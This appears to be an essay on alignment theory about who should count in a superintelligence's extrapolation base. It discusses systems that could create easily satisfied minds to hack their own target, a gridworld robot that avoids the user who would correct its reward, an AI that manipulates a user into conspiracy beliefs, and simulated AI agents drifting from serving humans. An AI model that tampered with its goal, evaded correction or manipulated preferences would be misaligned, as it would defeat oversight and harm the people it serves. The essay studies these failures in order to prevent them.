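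He tells you that he is about to make your life better by injecting you with an addictive drug. From now on, you will wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The desire is neither pleasant nor painful, but it becomes very painful if you don't fulfill it within an hour. You will always have plenty of the drug. The injections and their after-effects are neither pleasant nor painful, and you will otherwise spend your days as you do now.

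You would presumably prefer not to become an addict, and you would always regret it afterwards. But these desires might be much weaker than the cravings, and you would have a new craving to fulfil each morning. On a summative theory, the injection therefore benefits you. Parfit finds this implausible and prefers theories that appeal only to global preferences, which concern a whole life or a part of it considered as a whole. You have already taken the morning cravings into account in preferring not to be addicted, so they do not count again.

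The example shows that a large sum of fulfilled desires need not be good for the person who has them. It is less informative about creating people, because the addict had a life before the injection and would have refused it, while a lamp-lover has no earlier self who could refuse. The original members of the base are more like the addict. The system serves their combined volitions, and it proposes to add trillions of easily granted wishes that they would reject if they considered the outcome as a whole. The comparison is imperfect because the addict's desires all belong to one person, and a population has no single mind that could hold a preference about its future.

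New desires sometimes seem to benefit people. Dietz mentions the plausible thought that you can do a friend good by introducing her to a hobby or a dish she will come to love. He calls theories "proactive" if they count acquiring satisfied desires as a benefit in itself, and "reactive" if they hold that only satisfying existing desires can benefit someone. He finds both kinds of theory attractive but thinks it is hard to formulate a reactive one without significant drawbacks.

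A proactive theory would also support changing the minds that already exist. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments*, an online essay, considers a pill that gives a man new desires and attachments. He ends up more satisfied overall, and nobody deceives him about his life. If satisfaction is all that matters, he ought to take it. A system that aimed only at satisfaction could give such a pill to all 8 billion humans without making anyone new.

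### Minds that benefit more than anyone else loses

Robert Nozick described the "utility monster" in 1974 as an objection to utilitarianism. The monster gains far more from whatever other people give up for it than they lose, so maximizing total welfare means sacrificing everyone else to it. The digital minds that Shulman and Bostrom describe could turn resources into well-being far more efficiently than humans do, which would make the problem a practical one.

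Suppose the system can spend all its resources on one new mind with a welfare of 8 trillion. On the total view, this is as good as creating 8 trillion lamp-lovers with a welfare of 1 each. On the average view, it is far better, because it adds only one life to divide by and raises the average to about 1,000. Critical-level views take almost nothing off the value of creating this mind, since they subtract their fixed amount only once.

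On person-affecting views and on Fehige's, nobody has a reason to create the monster for its own sake, but those views do not rule out feeding one that already exists. Its welfare then counts like anybody else's, and if it goes hungry, its frustration may exceed everyone else's combined. Alexander compared Dr. Evil to a utility monster in a case where the trillion copies already existed, which is where the comparison is strongest. A system that has not yet created any minds faces a different choice, and many people who would feed an existing monster would also say that nobody should make one.

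### Being worth creating and having a say

Even if creating the lamp-lovers would be good, it doesn't follow that they should help decide what the system does. A reader of *Hacking the CEV for Fun and Profit* made a similar distinction, writing that how to count people when adding up utility is a moral question and that giving each person one vote would need a separate justification. Having a happy baby may be good, but that doesn't mean the baby should vote on the national budget. Someone could likewise think that the lamp-lovers' happiness deserves protection, but not that minds interested only in a lamp should decide how humans live.

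The motive for creating a mind does not show what rights the mind has. If a politician fathered hundreds of children to win a future election, he would be acting badly, but the children would still be entitled to vote when they grew up.

Under the rule that Moret rejects, a new mind adds its satisfaction to the score and also changes what the system is trying to achieve. The rule therefore merges the question of what is good with the question of what a system should aim at. Moret says his own proposal is about what it would be morally best to have a superintelligence aim at, and is not meant as a theory of what is good. So the total view could be true, and it could still be a mistake to build a system that serves whoever exists after it acts.

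### A base as a way of deciding

One reply to Alexander is that an extrapolation base is part of a procedure for answering moral questions, including this one. Yudkowsky proposed CEV partly so that programmers would not have to write their own moral conclusions into a machine. Any answer to whether 8 trillion lamp-lovers are worth more than humanity is such a conclusion, and a very consequential one. Builders who tell a system to maximize the satisfaction of everyone it creates have adopted something close to the total view on everyone's behalf, perhaps without noticing.

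If the total view is correct, the members may come to accept it once they know more and have thought for longer, and they could then ask for the lamp-lovers. If they reject it after the same reflection, the system has no authority to act on it. Either way, the system should not settle the question by adding members whose wants favour one answer. Singer wrote that three decades of ingenious proposals had not produced a view of these choices that most philosophers found even tolerably satisfactory. Builders therefore have little reason to trust any one proposal enough to make it permanent.

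A defender of the total view can object that the members are judging their own case. They would have to approve a plan that takes everything from them, while the minds who would benefit are absent. More knowledge might make people more generous, but perhaps not generous enough to approve it. If the total view is true and w is 1, their refusal would prevent two thousand times as much welfare as it preserved. Moret concedes that if there are moral truths, CEV and his own version of it might not find them.

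But including the possible beneficiaries would not make the judges impartial. For every possible mind that wants the lamp lit, there is another that wants it dark, so whoever chooses which of them to include would largely determine the verdict. A mistaken refusal would also be easier to correct than a mistaken approval. Members who refuse can still decide to create the minds later, though on the total view the delay would lose real value. If they approve and then regret it, they would face trillions of minds with claims of their own.

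The procedural reply is therefore a strong argument against letting the system answer the question, but a weaker one for any particular list of members, because it does not show that existing humans are the right people to decide.

### What people would owe to minds already made

If people regain control after the system has made its lamp-lovers, they may believe that creating them was a mistake, but the lamp-lovers still have their claims. Dietz imagines that someone hypnotizes a woman into wanting a copy of *The Song of Roland*. He says the hypnosis may have done her no good, but now that she wants the book, owning it would benefit her, and other people have a reason to buy it for her. He thinks this is also true if a bystander knows about the hypnosis in advance and cannot prevent it. On this reasoning, people who fail to stop the system have a reason to keep the lamp lit.

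*Modal Ethics* (2018), a draft book on the moral status of possible people, similarly distinguishes creating people from treating them well. Its argument does not imply that adding people would make the world better. On its account, though, anyone who creates them must not leave them worse off than they could be, unless improving their lives would require too great a sacrifice from the people who were there first. Keeping one lamp lit would take very little, but running 8 trillion minds could use everything the humans have. If most of those resources go to keeping the minds running, returning half to the humans would mean switching off about 4 trillion minds.

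Alexander guessed that a fairly nice human who gained godlike power would destroy Dr. Evil's copies and imprison the original. If the copies are people, that means killing a trillion of them for something the original did.

On Singer's view of killing, the answer would depend on what the minds are like. He argues that beings who see themselves as existing over time can want to go on living, and that creating someone else does not make up for frustrating that wish. Beings that are conscious but not self-aware have no such wish, so killing one painlessly goes against none of its preferences, and another equally happy being can replace it. If lamp-lovers are of this simpler kind, people could delete them and leave the lamp burning without frustrating any of their wishes. Their happiness would still be lost unless other minds replaced it.

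Relying on this distinction would be risky. A respondent to Singer points out that a cow walking toward greener grass has an interest that a painless death would frustrate, even if she has no concept of death. Lamp-lovers might also have wants that nobody has noticed. And since CEV counts what a mind would want if it knew more, a lamp-lover that doesn't yet understand that it could go on living might want to go on living after extrapolation. People would have to rule this out before switching off trillions of minds, and the system that designed those minds might be the only source of evidence.

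People could instead leave the lamp-lovers running and give their wants no weight. This would avoid killing them, but it would also leave them unprotected. Parfit considers a similar fix for the case of the addict, which is to ignore any desire that a person would prefer not to have. He rejects it because someone in great pain would prefer not to have the desire for the pain to stop, and a theory that ignored this desire would imply that the pain was not bad for him. Similarly, if the system ignored every mind that the original members would prefer not to have created, it would give the lamp-lovers' pain no weight even if the lamp went out and they were in agony.

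## Letting those who already exist decide which minds are made

Under Moret's own proposal, the system takes the action expected to best fulfil the coherent extrapolated volition of all sentient beings alive at that moment. If the action creates new beings, the system adds their volitions to the base before it decides again. In the earlier example, spending everything on 8 trillion lamp-lovers scored 0.999 because the lamp-lovers helped judge the result. Here only the 8 billion humans judge it, and their satisfaction would fall from 0.50 to 0, so the system would not spend everything on lamp-lovers.

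Under this approach, those who already exist decide which new minds are made, and every new mind joins the group whose values the AI system is meant to serve. Fixing that group at a date would instead exclude anyone who came to exist later.

### Why the members would refuse

Moret expects the members to use this power wisely because their extrapolated volitions would reflect knowledge of how the system works. The members would understand that preferring one action to another can also mean preferring that certain minds be made, and that those minds will later join the base and influence the system. Their extrapolated volitions would therefore not favor any action that ended with lamp-lovers in control. Moret concludes that his proposal prevents the reward hacking.

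Members don't need foresight to reject a plan that immediately leaves them with nothing, but they do need it to reject one whose immediate effects are mild. Suppose the system proposes making 16 billion lamp-lovers to run the power stations. Making and satisfying them takes 0.2 per cent of all resources, so each human's share falls only from 1 unit to 0.998, and a member who considered only the immediate results would approve. But the newcomers would make up two thirds of the base, so from the next round the system would mostly serve minds that care only about a lamp.

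Moret also expects the victims of a cruel plan to stop it once they exist and join the base. Some members who foresee this would drop the plan, but others might ask for creatures designed to accept how they are treated. Moret's low bar for sentience makes it hard to keep such creatures out of the base, but it does not prevent anyone from designing them to be content with their condition.

### Judging the future by the present goal

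Researchers in reinforcement learning have studied a similar remedy for a single machine. An ordinary machine of this kind maximizes the rewards it will actually receive, Σ R(Sₜ; Θₜ), where Sₜ is the state of the world at step t and Θₜ is the setting of its reward function at that step. It can increase this sum by changing the setting. Everitt and Hutter trace the remedy to a 2007 design by Schmidhuber for programs that can rewrite any part of their own code. They call it current-reward-function optimization. At step k, the machine maximizes

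Σ R(Sₜ; Θₖ), summed over the later steps t.

The machine scores every future state by its current goal, so it gains no reward merely by adopting an easier goal later. Moret's proposal has the same structure if Θ stands for the extrapolation base.

The goal can still change for other reasons, and the machine will then serve the new one. For example, it might push rocks into a goal area and later push them out again. One version of the machine plans as if it would always pursue its present goal. Another takes into account that its later actions will serve the later goal. Everitt and Hutter work out the best policy for each version in their grid of rocks and diamonds. This time the robot's settings initially reward rocks instead of diamonds, and stepping on the user's square corrects them.

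| Robot | Best policy |
|---|---|
| Maximizes the rewards it will receive | Changes the settings to reward both objects, then collects both |
| Uses its present goal and ignores changes to it | Neither avoids the user nor touches the settings, and ends up gathering diamonds as intended |
| Uses its present goal and foresees changes to it | Avoids both the user and the settings, and gathers rocks |

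The last robot avoids the user because a corrected robot would stop gathering rocks.

A system that serves a population and ignores changes to its base would not create newcomers for their votes. It would make the 16 billion power workers because they were useful, and would then end up serving them. A system that foresees changes to its base would refuse to make the workers, but it would also have a reason to refuse to make minds that ought to exist. Suppose today's members care too little about animals, even after extrapolation, and could create minds that would care more. They would foresee that these minds would divert resources to animals, and might block their creation for the same reason that the robot avoids its user.

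Moret's argument depends on foresight, so his proposal has this drawback. Unlike the robot, though, his members may want to be corrected. Someone who has reflected for a long time might welcome minds that will understand more than they do, even if it means losing influence. But then new minds will be considered fairly only if the present members are generous, and Moret opened the base because he did not want to rely on human generosity.

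Everitt and Hutter show that a machine that ignores changes to its reward function has no incentive to influence that function, but their result rests on two assumptions that a population does not meet. The first is that the reward function has no direct effect on the world. But new minds use electricity, do work and influence their neighbours. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites an experiment in which automated agents raised cooperation across a whole network by encouraging it between particular pairs of people. The second assumption is that the score at each step depends only on the state of the world and not on what the reward function has become. But people can care who belongs to their society and who has a say in it. So a system that ignored votes entirely could still have many reasons to make minds, and its base would change as a side effect.

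### Eight ways to judge a change of preferences

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study an AI that can change the preferences of the person it serves. In their model, T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that action a, taken in situation s when the person is in mental state θ, leads to situation s′ and mental state θ′. Each mental state θ has its own reward function R_θ, so a person can rate the same event differently before and after changing. The model does not specify which rating counts. If no policy is best under the reward function of every mental state the person could reach, Carroll and colleagues call the case normatively ambiguous.

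In their main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. In his natural state, Bob rates being left alone at 10 and being shown the theories at −100. Once influenced, he rates being left alone at −100 and being shown the theories at 100. The table applies four definitions of alignment to three rounds, starting from Bob's natural state.

| Preferences that judge the result | Total if the AI does nothing | Total if it always shows the theories |
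|---|---|---|
| Those Bob has at the start | 30 | −300 |
| Those he has at each step | 30 | 100 |
| Those he has at the end | 30 | 300 |
| Those he would have had without the AI | 30 | −300 |

An AI that judges by Bob's current or final preferences has reason to turn him into a conspiracy theorist. Judging by his initial preferences avoids this, but if he were already a conspiracy theorist, the AI would try to keep him one even if he began to change his mind. Initial preferences can also lead to changes that a person regrets. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet. An AI that judges by this ambition encourages him until he becomes one, and continues after he has come to hate it. Judging by the preferences he would have had without the AI gives the same result. It also prevents the AI from helping people improve their preferences more than they would have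 alone.

The other four definitions have problems as well:

- An AI could maximize current satisfaction on condition that people's preferences develop exactly as they would have without it. Often the only way to meet this condition is to do nothing.
- It could look just one step ahead. This rules out slow manipulation but not clickbait, which works immediately.
- It could serve one set of preferences that its designers consider correct. Carroll and colleagues put Yudkowsky's CEV here. Somebody must choose the correct set, and pursuing it can still push a person away from it, as in Derek's case.
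- It could act only if every set of preferences the person might reach rates the policy at least as highly as inaction, and then choose a policy that no other such policy beats. This also often leaves only inaction.

Carroll and colleagues find that all eight definitions either encourage unwanted influence or are too cautious. Their examples are small and invented, so they show that each definition can fail, but not how often it would. Another example suggests that adding another formula would not help. Diana is tired and does not want her AI trainer to nudge her into exercising, but once she is active she wants the nudges. The numbers and rules are the same as in Bob's case, yet many people who would protect Bob would want the trainer to nudge Diana. A formula that uses only the ratings cannot treat the two cases differently.

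Moret's proposal has the present members judge the whole plan, and lets the enlarged base make a new plan afterwards. This differs from the definition that uses the preferences held at each step. A system that added up satisfaction under that definition would still make lamp-lovers. Suppose the same resources are available every round. If the system leaves the humans alone, their average satisfaction is 0.50 a round, or 1.5 over three rounds. If it devotes everything to lamp-lovers, the average is 0 in the first round, when only humans are judging, and 0.999 in each of the next two, for a total of about 2.0.

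In Carroll and colleagues' terms, this means judging by initial preferences but replanning at every step, which they describe as "essentially identical" to the version of current-reward-function optimization that ignores changes. Replanning helps Derek, because the AI stops pushing poetry once he hates it. It does not help Bob if he has already become a conspiracy theorist, and it would not help humans if lamp-lovers already outnumbered them.

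### Adding people instead of changing them

Carroll and colleagues say their model could easily describe a collective whose combined preferences change. Θ would then be the set of populations the system could bring about, each with its combined volition. Adding people differs from changing them in ways that affect several of the definitions.

After a system adds minds, the original members are still present with their own wants, unlike Bob's earlier self, who is no longer there to object once Bob has changed. The system therefore does not have to reconstruct what the original members would have said, which makes it easier to judge by earlier preferences and favours Moret's proposal.

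Judging the system by the preferences that would have existed without it is much harsher on new minds than on changed ones. Bob would have existed and had preferences anyway, but the new minds would not have existed, so this standard would ignore what they want, however long they lived or however badly they suffered.

The most cautious definition would rule out almost every policy, because for nearly any policy, a capable system could create a population that would hate it. For example, if the system could create minds that want the lamp dark, it would not be allowed to light the lamp, even if nobody ever makes those minds.

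The model's reward functions also cannot directly rate a change from one set of preferences to another, which Carroll and colleagues list among its limitations. Moret's proposal needs such ratings, because its members rate these changes when they consider whom they want to join them. The result about the eight definitions therefore does not prove that his proposal fails. But members who can rate such changes still have to decide which ones are legitimate, and nobody has reduced that decision to a formula.

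### Twenty-five small steps

Even if the members approve every newcomer, the base can change radically. Suppose that in each round they approve new minds equal to 10 per cent of the current base. Each round's newcomers then make up only one eleventh of the base when they arrive.

| Rounds | Size of the base | Original members' share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 billion | 100% |
| 1 | 8.8 billion | 91% |
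| 5 | 12.9 billion | 62% |
| 8 | 17.1 billion | 47% |
| 15 | 33.4 billion | 24% |
| 25 | 86.7 billion | 9% |

The original members lose their majority in the eighth round. This need not change the target if newcomers want the same things as existing members. But suppose each mind's volition is a point on a line, members accept newcomers up to one unit from the base's current average, and each batch is one unit away in the same direction. The average then moves by one eleventh of a unit each round, or about 2.3 units over 25 rounds. The last batch is about 3.2 units from where the average started. The original members would have rejected those minds at the outset, but the base admits them because they are only one unit from its current average.

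Members with foresight could predict this, but Moret's proposal gives them no good way to prevent it, because they decide only what happens while they are the base. If they want one round of newcomers but not twenty-five, they can refuse the first batch or trust later bases to stop. They could also try to pass on their caution by asking for newcomers who would be strict about admitting others.

Not all drift in values is a failure. Kanwal and Tran cite surveys showing that values differ between generations, and research suggesting that societies change as people with different early lives replace their elders. Few people would let those now living permanently veto such change. Kanwal and Tran propose that alignment should govern how an AI influences the way people's preferences change over time, so that the change remains coherent, well informed, free of manipulation and endorsed on reflection.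 Someone could then object to the change as a whole even if people had approved every step. But whoever judges the whole change must belong to some generation, and the first population may judge it differently from the last.

Drift may also favour the minds that reproduce fastest. Chassang (2026), in *Interactive Alignment*, simulated 100 farms run by AI agents, each with a short written constitution. Farms grow either barley or hops, trade to make beer, and decide how much beer to give to humans and how much to invest in expansion. Forty farms are replaced each round, mostly by offshoots of the farms that invested the most, and each new farm inherits its parent's constitution. Agents also revise their constitutions every round. Chassang ran the simulation ten times for each starting constitution, with 100 rounds per run.

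| Starting constitution | Share of beer given to humans | Trades completed |
|---|---|---|
| Give humans at least half | 14% | 99% |
| Also refuse to trade with farms that promise humans less than 40 per cent | 22% | 92% |
| Also refuse to trade with farms that lack such rules, including this one | 27% | 76% |

The last constitution resembles a base that admits a new mind only if that mind would keep the admission rule. The constitution slowed the drift but did not stop it, and by rounds 80 to 100 alignment had fallen to about 6 per cent across the three groups. The strictest rule also prevented so much trade that humans received about as much beer in total as under the simpler ban. Chassang's mathematical model explains the collapse. Strict farms do well when they are a large majority, but once they are a minority they give away beer and refuse most trading partners, so they shrink even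 faster. A "pragmatic" constitution, which is generous and strict only while its followers are a large enough majority, kept humans better supplied with beer for longer.

Chassang set high rates of replacement and revision to speed up the simulation, so the number of rounds means little. The farms also compete instead of deciding together which farms should exist, and no agent has to judge by the extrapolated volition of the whole population. The results therefore apply most directly to a base whose members can each make new minds with their own resources. In such a base, the minds that devote the most resources to copying themselves will tend to gain influence, even if nobody planned to change the target.

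### When the members disagree

Moret's case for foresight is strongest when the members have a common interest. If they are divided, foresight can give some of them a reason to want newcomers.

Suppose 60 per cent of the 8 billion humans want to settle other planets and 40 per cent want to leave them wild. If a simple majority decides which minds the system makes, the settlers can ask for 24 billion minds that share their view, which would reduce their opponents from 40 to 10 per cent of the base. At 0.001 unit per mind, this would take 0.3 per cent of all resources. The settlers understand exactly how the new minds will change the target, and want them for that reason.

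Moret's proposal calls for agreement, so a system that followed it strictly would not act on a bare majority. If the system needed 90 per cent support, the opponents could block the 24 billion minds. But any group larger than 10 per cent of the base could then also block minds that almost everybody else would welcome. A small group might do so as a bargaining tactic, although extrapolation might remove such motives. The proposal defines whose volitions count at each moment, but how well it protects a minority depends on the aggregation rule.

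The outcome also depends on what happens when the members fail to agree. If the system makes no minds but people remain free to have children or build digital minds themselves, whichever faction reproduces faster will gain influence without the others' consent. If the system instead prevents everyone from making minds, no one can have children until the members agree.

### Mistakes about what the members would approve

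The system estimates what the members would want after extrapolation instead of holding a vote, and its estimates can be wrong. Suppose it considers 10,000 designs for new minds, and the members would reject them all. If it wrongly judges one in a thousand acceptable, about ten will pass. If it then chooses the design with the highest estimated approval, it will tend to favour those whose approval it has most overestimated. Its estimates therefore need to be more accurate when it searches more designs.

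There may also be more than one defensible estimate. Kanwal and Tran cite experiments in which people preferred a medical treatment when researchers described it by its survival rate instead of its death rate, although the odds were identical. Members might likewise give one answer if asked whether to create a billion happy minds and another if asked whether to give a billion strangers a say over members' lives. Extrapolation should reduce such effects, but someone still has to specify how to weigh the different descriptions.

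Creating the wrong minds can be harder to detect than most mistakes, because the new minds join the base that judges the result. If the system misjudges what the members want for a park, they will still dislike the park afterwards, and the system can correct it. If it mistakenly creates a batch of minds equal to 10 per cent of the base, the original members still hold 91 per cent in the next round and can stop further batches. If the batch is nine times the size of the base, the newcomers hold 90 per cent. The system may then estimate everyone's volitions perfectly and correctly conclude that the base approves of the newcomers, so checking the base's approval afterwards would not reveal the error.

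### Minds that others make

Moret's proposal restricts only the system, so anyone else who makes minds can still change the base. Dr. Evil's trillion copies would count as soon as they existed. So would 20 billion contented digital workers built by a company that gave no thought to the AI's target.

A system that ignores changes to its base when it plans would let the company go ahead unless the workers harmed the present members in some other way. It would then serve a population in which humans were a minority. A system that foresees those changes might stop the company, and would also have a reason to monitor every computer capable of running a mind. Everitt and Hutter say the choice between their versions depends on whether it matters more to protect the goal from accidents or to let users change it. A population needs both, because it has to resist large numbers of manufactured voters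 and still make room for the next generation.

The members might ask the system to allow ordinary births but ban the mass production of minds. This would probably suit most humans, but the system would enforce the ban only while the base supported it. If the company evaded the ban once and created its 20 billion workers, they would make up about 71 per cent of the base. If they opposed the ban, the system would lift it under majority rule.

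## Fixing membership beyond the system's reach

If the builders closed the list of members before switching the system on, neither the company's workers nor the system's own creations could ever join it. The membership rule would refer to a past fact, such as who was alive on 1 January of the launch year. The system could investigate that fact but not change it, so its target would be uninfluenceable.

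### A list closed at a date

The table scores five plans under two rules, using the earlier example of 8 billion original members. One rule averages satisfaction over everyone alive after the system acts, and the other averages it over the people on the list.

| What the system does | Average over everyone alive afterwards | Average over the list |
|---|---|---|
| Makes no new minds | 0.50 | 0.50 |
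| Spends 0.1% of resources on lamp-lovers | 0.75 | 0.4995 |
| Spends 10% on lamp-lovers | 0.995 | 0.45 |
| Spends everything on lamp-lovers | 0.999 | 0 |
| Kills half of the members and divides the resources among the rest | 1 | 0.50 |

Each lamp-lover uses resources that people on the list would have had, and its satisfaction adds nothing to the second score, so the system scores highest by making no lamp-lovers. It would still make minds that people on the list wanted, such as their children, or minds whose work benefited them.

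The last row assumes that the dead stay on the list with a satisfaction of 0. Killing half of the members then leaves the average unchanged, and any grief among the survivors lowers it. If the rule counted only living people on the list, the system could again raise its average by killing members who were hard to satisfy.

No system can change who existed on a past date, but people can prepare for a future one, as Dr. Evil did with only a week's notice. A reader of *Hacking the CEV for Fun and Profit* suggested dating the base to when CEV was first proposed, since nobody could have copied or killed people to influence it before then. Yudkowsky proposed it in 2004, so this would exclude everyone under about 41 at the time of the story.

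Another reader asked what would make any date fair. Counting only the people alive in 2000 favours groups that grew quickly during the twentieth century, so someone could argue for 1900 instead, and then for some earlier year. The reader also asked why Dr. Evil's increase was less legitimate than the growth of those groups.

The commenter Gunnar Zarncke answered that Dr. Evil acted on purpose, and proposed ignoring every deliberate change in population, whether by cloning, birth control or murder. Another commenter, Jiro, pointed out that nobody suggests adding a couple of million Carthaginians to make up for those Rome wiped out. Zarncke replied that Rome had not been trying to influence CEV, and that such claims lapse once societies forget them. Even under this narrower test, the builders would have to find out why people had copied themselves or had children.

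Any cutoff date for membership before launch works equally well to stop the system from adding members. The builders need an earlier date only to guard against other people doing the same, and each year they move it back excludes the people born in that year.

If the base included every possible human, it would need no cutoff date, because nobody can add to the set of possible minds. When a reader suggested this, Wei Dai replied that it would require a definition of "human" that could distinguish human minds from all other possible minds. The builders might choose a typical mind and count every mind close enough to it, but they could then get any target they liked by their choice of mind. If they instead used the average of all living humans, Dr. Evil could shift the average with his copies.

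### When people on the list change

A list of names does not settle whose wants count later. Suppose Alice is on the list, and after the system launches, a company uploads her and runs a million copies. If every copy counts as Alice, the list can still gain new minds. Or suppose the system gives Alice a drug that leaves her wanting only a lit lamp. The list is the same, but the system now needs almost no resources to satisfy one of its members.

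The builders can prevent both by fixing Alice's mind as well as her name. The system would then extrapolate Alice as she was on the closing date and ignore what later happened to her or her copies. But it would have to reconstruct billions of minds as they were on that date, using old records and people who have since changed.

Small children would be especially difficult because they have few settled views. To extrapolate a two-year-old's values, the system must model her growing up, and the result may depend on which upbringing it models.

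The wording of the rule can also make membership depend on events after the closing date. On Arbital, Yudkowsky would include cryonics patients, people frozen at death in the hope of later revival, provided they are retrievable. The rule could test whether a patient's brain still holds enough information for revival on the closing date. If it instead tested whether anyone ever revives the patient, the system could choose which patients to admit, because revival depends on what the system does.

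### The world in which nobody switched it on

A counterfactual base consists of the minds that would have existed if nobody had switched the system on. Unlike a closed list, it can include future generations.

Armstrong and colleagues explain the idea with three instructions to a machine about an envelope that contains its goal:

- If the machine must pursue the goal that somebody wrote in the envelope an hour ago, it cannot influence the goal.
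- If it must pursue whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, it can write an easy goal and put that inside.
- If it must pursue the goal that the envelope would have contained in an hour had nobody turned the machine on, it again has no influence. It can still write its own message, but the message gives it no information about what would otherwise have been there.

They show how to convert any learning process, however riggable, into an uninfluenceable one:

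P(R | η_π, μ) = Σ P(hₙ | π, μ) P(R | hₙ, ρ), summed over the complete histories hₙ.

Here ρ is the original learning process, and π is a default policy that the designers choose in advance. For each possible environment μ, the machine calculates how likely each history would be if it followed the default policy. It then calculates which goal R the original process would have produced after each history, and averages the results. The formula does not depend on what the machine actually does.

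The comparison agent in their gridworld experiment used this method. Its default policy was to walk east, towards the mother, so the researchers treated her answer as correct. The formula prevents the machine from choosing whom to ask, but only because the designers have already made that decision.

For a population, the natural default is that the system stays off. Lamp-lovers get no weight if no one would have made them in that case. But the system must then estimate an entire history that never happens, including births, deaths, wars and inventions, and what the people in it would have wanted on reflection.

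That history might also go badly. On Arbital, Yudkowsky argues that an AI should not simply predict what civilizations would think in a thousand years and adopt that, because without the AI's help, people might by then have accidentally put themselves in a state of constant bliss while trying to modify their own brains.

The builders must also specify what they would have done instead of switching the system on. If they would have launched a similar system the next day, that system might have filled the world with lamp-lovers, who would then belong to the base.

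Even a small chance of this could matter. Suppose that in the world without the system there is a 1 per cent chance that somebody makes 8 trillion lamp-lovers, and that 8 billion humans exist either way. Armstrong and colleagues' formula calculates a target for each history and then averages the targets, so a lit lamp gets about 1 per cent of the weight. If the builders instead pooled all the minds expected to exist, the 80 billion expected lamp-lovers would outnumber the humans ten to one, and a lit lamp would get about 91 per cent of the weight.

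Over time, the base would also include a shrinking share of the people actually alive. A powerful system would affect when couples meet and conceive, so after a few generations almost none of the people alive would have been born without it. The system would then give weight to people who never exist and none to most living children. It could count the views those nonexistent people would have had about the world as votes, but it could not provide them with food or housing.

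### Serving those who came before the system

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, has proposed a system that would find the people it should serve by working out who could have prevented it from existing. Her plan is called PreDCA, short for Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance. *PreDCA*, an overview by Tamsin Leake, who warns of possible misunderstandings, describes roughly these steps:

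1. The system works out which programs the universe is running, with human minds counted as programs. A program is running if the world would look different had that program produced a different output.
2. It works out which of those programs are agents and what each one wants.
3. It looks for its precursors. An agent is a precursor if it could have prevented the system from existing by acting differently.
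4. It narrows the precursors down to those likely to be its user.
5. It combines the goals of the remaining candidates and acts on them.

The second step needs a measure of agency. For a program G and a possible goal U, Kosoy uses

g(G | U) = −log Pr(a random policy achieves U at least as well as G does).

Using base-2 logarithms, a program that only one in 1,024 random policies could match has a g of 10. Kosoy then subtracts the complexity of the goal, measured by the length of its shortest description. Without this penalty, a table would score very highly as an agent whose goal was to be exactly that table.

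The third step excludes created minds. A lamp-lover exists only because the system does, so it could not have prevented the system from existing. The system also serves each precursor as he was just before the system started, so it gains nothing by changing his wants afterwards.

Kosoy's plan is meant to find a user. Using the precursor test alone to choose a base for humanity would give odd results.

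| Candidate | Could it have prevented the system by acting differently? |
|---|---|
| The programmer at the keyboard | Yes |
| Dr. Evil, if he could have sabotaged the laboratory | Yes |
| A long-dead engineer whose invention the system depends on | Yes |
| A newborn baby far from the laboratory | Almost certainly not |
| A lamp-lover that the system made | No |

The test includes some of the dead and excludes powerless living people, whom Yudkowsky wanted to include. The fourth step deals with the dead by preferring agents that were causally close to the system when it started, so it would favor a person at the keyboard over someone in the next room. But this narrows the base toward the programmers alone, and Yudkowsky designed CEV partly to avoid giving them extra influence. A base for all of humanity would need a different rule for selecting members.

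The same step has to exclude false precursors. The system might suspect that it is running inside a simulation set up by a distant superintelligence, which would look like a precursor. Accepting only agents whose g falls in the human range should help, because a superintelligence would presumably score much higher. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), Kosoy renamed the plan Physicalist Superimitation and described it as a "hypothesized" protocol.

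### A question that the system has already asked

Leake has proposed another plan, question-answer counterfactual intervals (QACI), which identifies a past event. Before the system starts pursuing any goal, it generates a long random file, called the question, and sends it to a user. The user thinks about the file for a day and sends back an answer. The system then begins to pursue a goal that depends on what the user would have answered if the file had contained something else.

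The imagined file might ask for a precise statement of human values. The user's answer could become the next question, which the user in another imagined copy of the same day could improve, and so on until one of them marked the answer as final.

To do this, the system needs to find the original file in its model of the world. Leake's *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI* divides a world into the question and everything else, so that the system can replace the question with another. Leake expects the method to return garbage the vast majority of the time across arbitrary worlds, and hopes that the cases where it works will outweigh the noise. Leake and Persson later expressed the plan as mathematics in *formalizing the qaci alignment formal goal*.

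Minds that the system creates later cannot affect what the user would have written on a day that has already ended. But the plan fixes only who gives the answer, and that answer determines whom the system serves. If the final answer is "satisfy everyone who exists after you act", the system can still create its lamp-lovers. A wiser answer might be to close the base to new members or adopt Moret's rule. The user therefore writes the membership rule for everyone else, unless the builders run many such days with many people.

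The method might also create minds of its own. If the system predicts the user's answers by simulating him in full detail, each simulation might be a person who exists only to think about a question for a day.

### Ignoring effects that run through membership

Designers could instead let the base change but have the system plan as though its actions did not affect the base. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose this for what they call delicate parts of the world, such as a person's political beliefs. These parts are both subtle, meaning designers find it hard to say which outcomes to reward, and manipulable, meaning deliberate interference can easily do harm.

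They do not discuss populations, but membership seems to fit both conditions. Philosophers disagree about which populations are better, and a capable system could create almost any of them.

In a causal diagram like Everitt and Hutter's, the designers cut the paths from the action to the delicate part, and give that part the value it would have had under a default action. The system scores an action a by

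U(a, Z_ā),

where Z_ā is the value that the delicate part Z, here the membership, would have had under the default action ā. Making lamp-lovers gains the system nothing, because it calculates the result as if they had not joined.

Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to estimate the default. The designers can hold the delicate part at a fixed value, simulate what would happen under a trustworthy policy, or use a rule of thumb for how that part normally changes. Fixing membership permanently at its launch-day value gives the closed list, and simulating a policy of leaving the system off gives a counterfactual base. Farquhar and colleagues treat Armstrong's counterfactual method as a special case of their framework.

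In the simplest example, a machine has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1 point and the short route earns 10, but a person is blocking the short route. An ordinary machine pushes the person into the river and earns 10. A machine with a path-specific objective plans as though the person will stay put whatever the machine does, so it takes the long route.

In another version, the machine makes a random move one time in ten and sometimes pushes the person in by accident. It then takes the short route, because it treats the person's current position as fixed. A system that treated membership this way would never make lamp-lovers to gain their votes, but if some came into existence by accident, it would start serving them.

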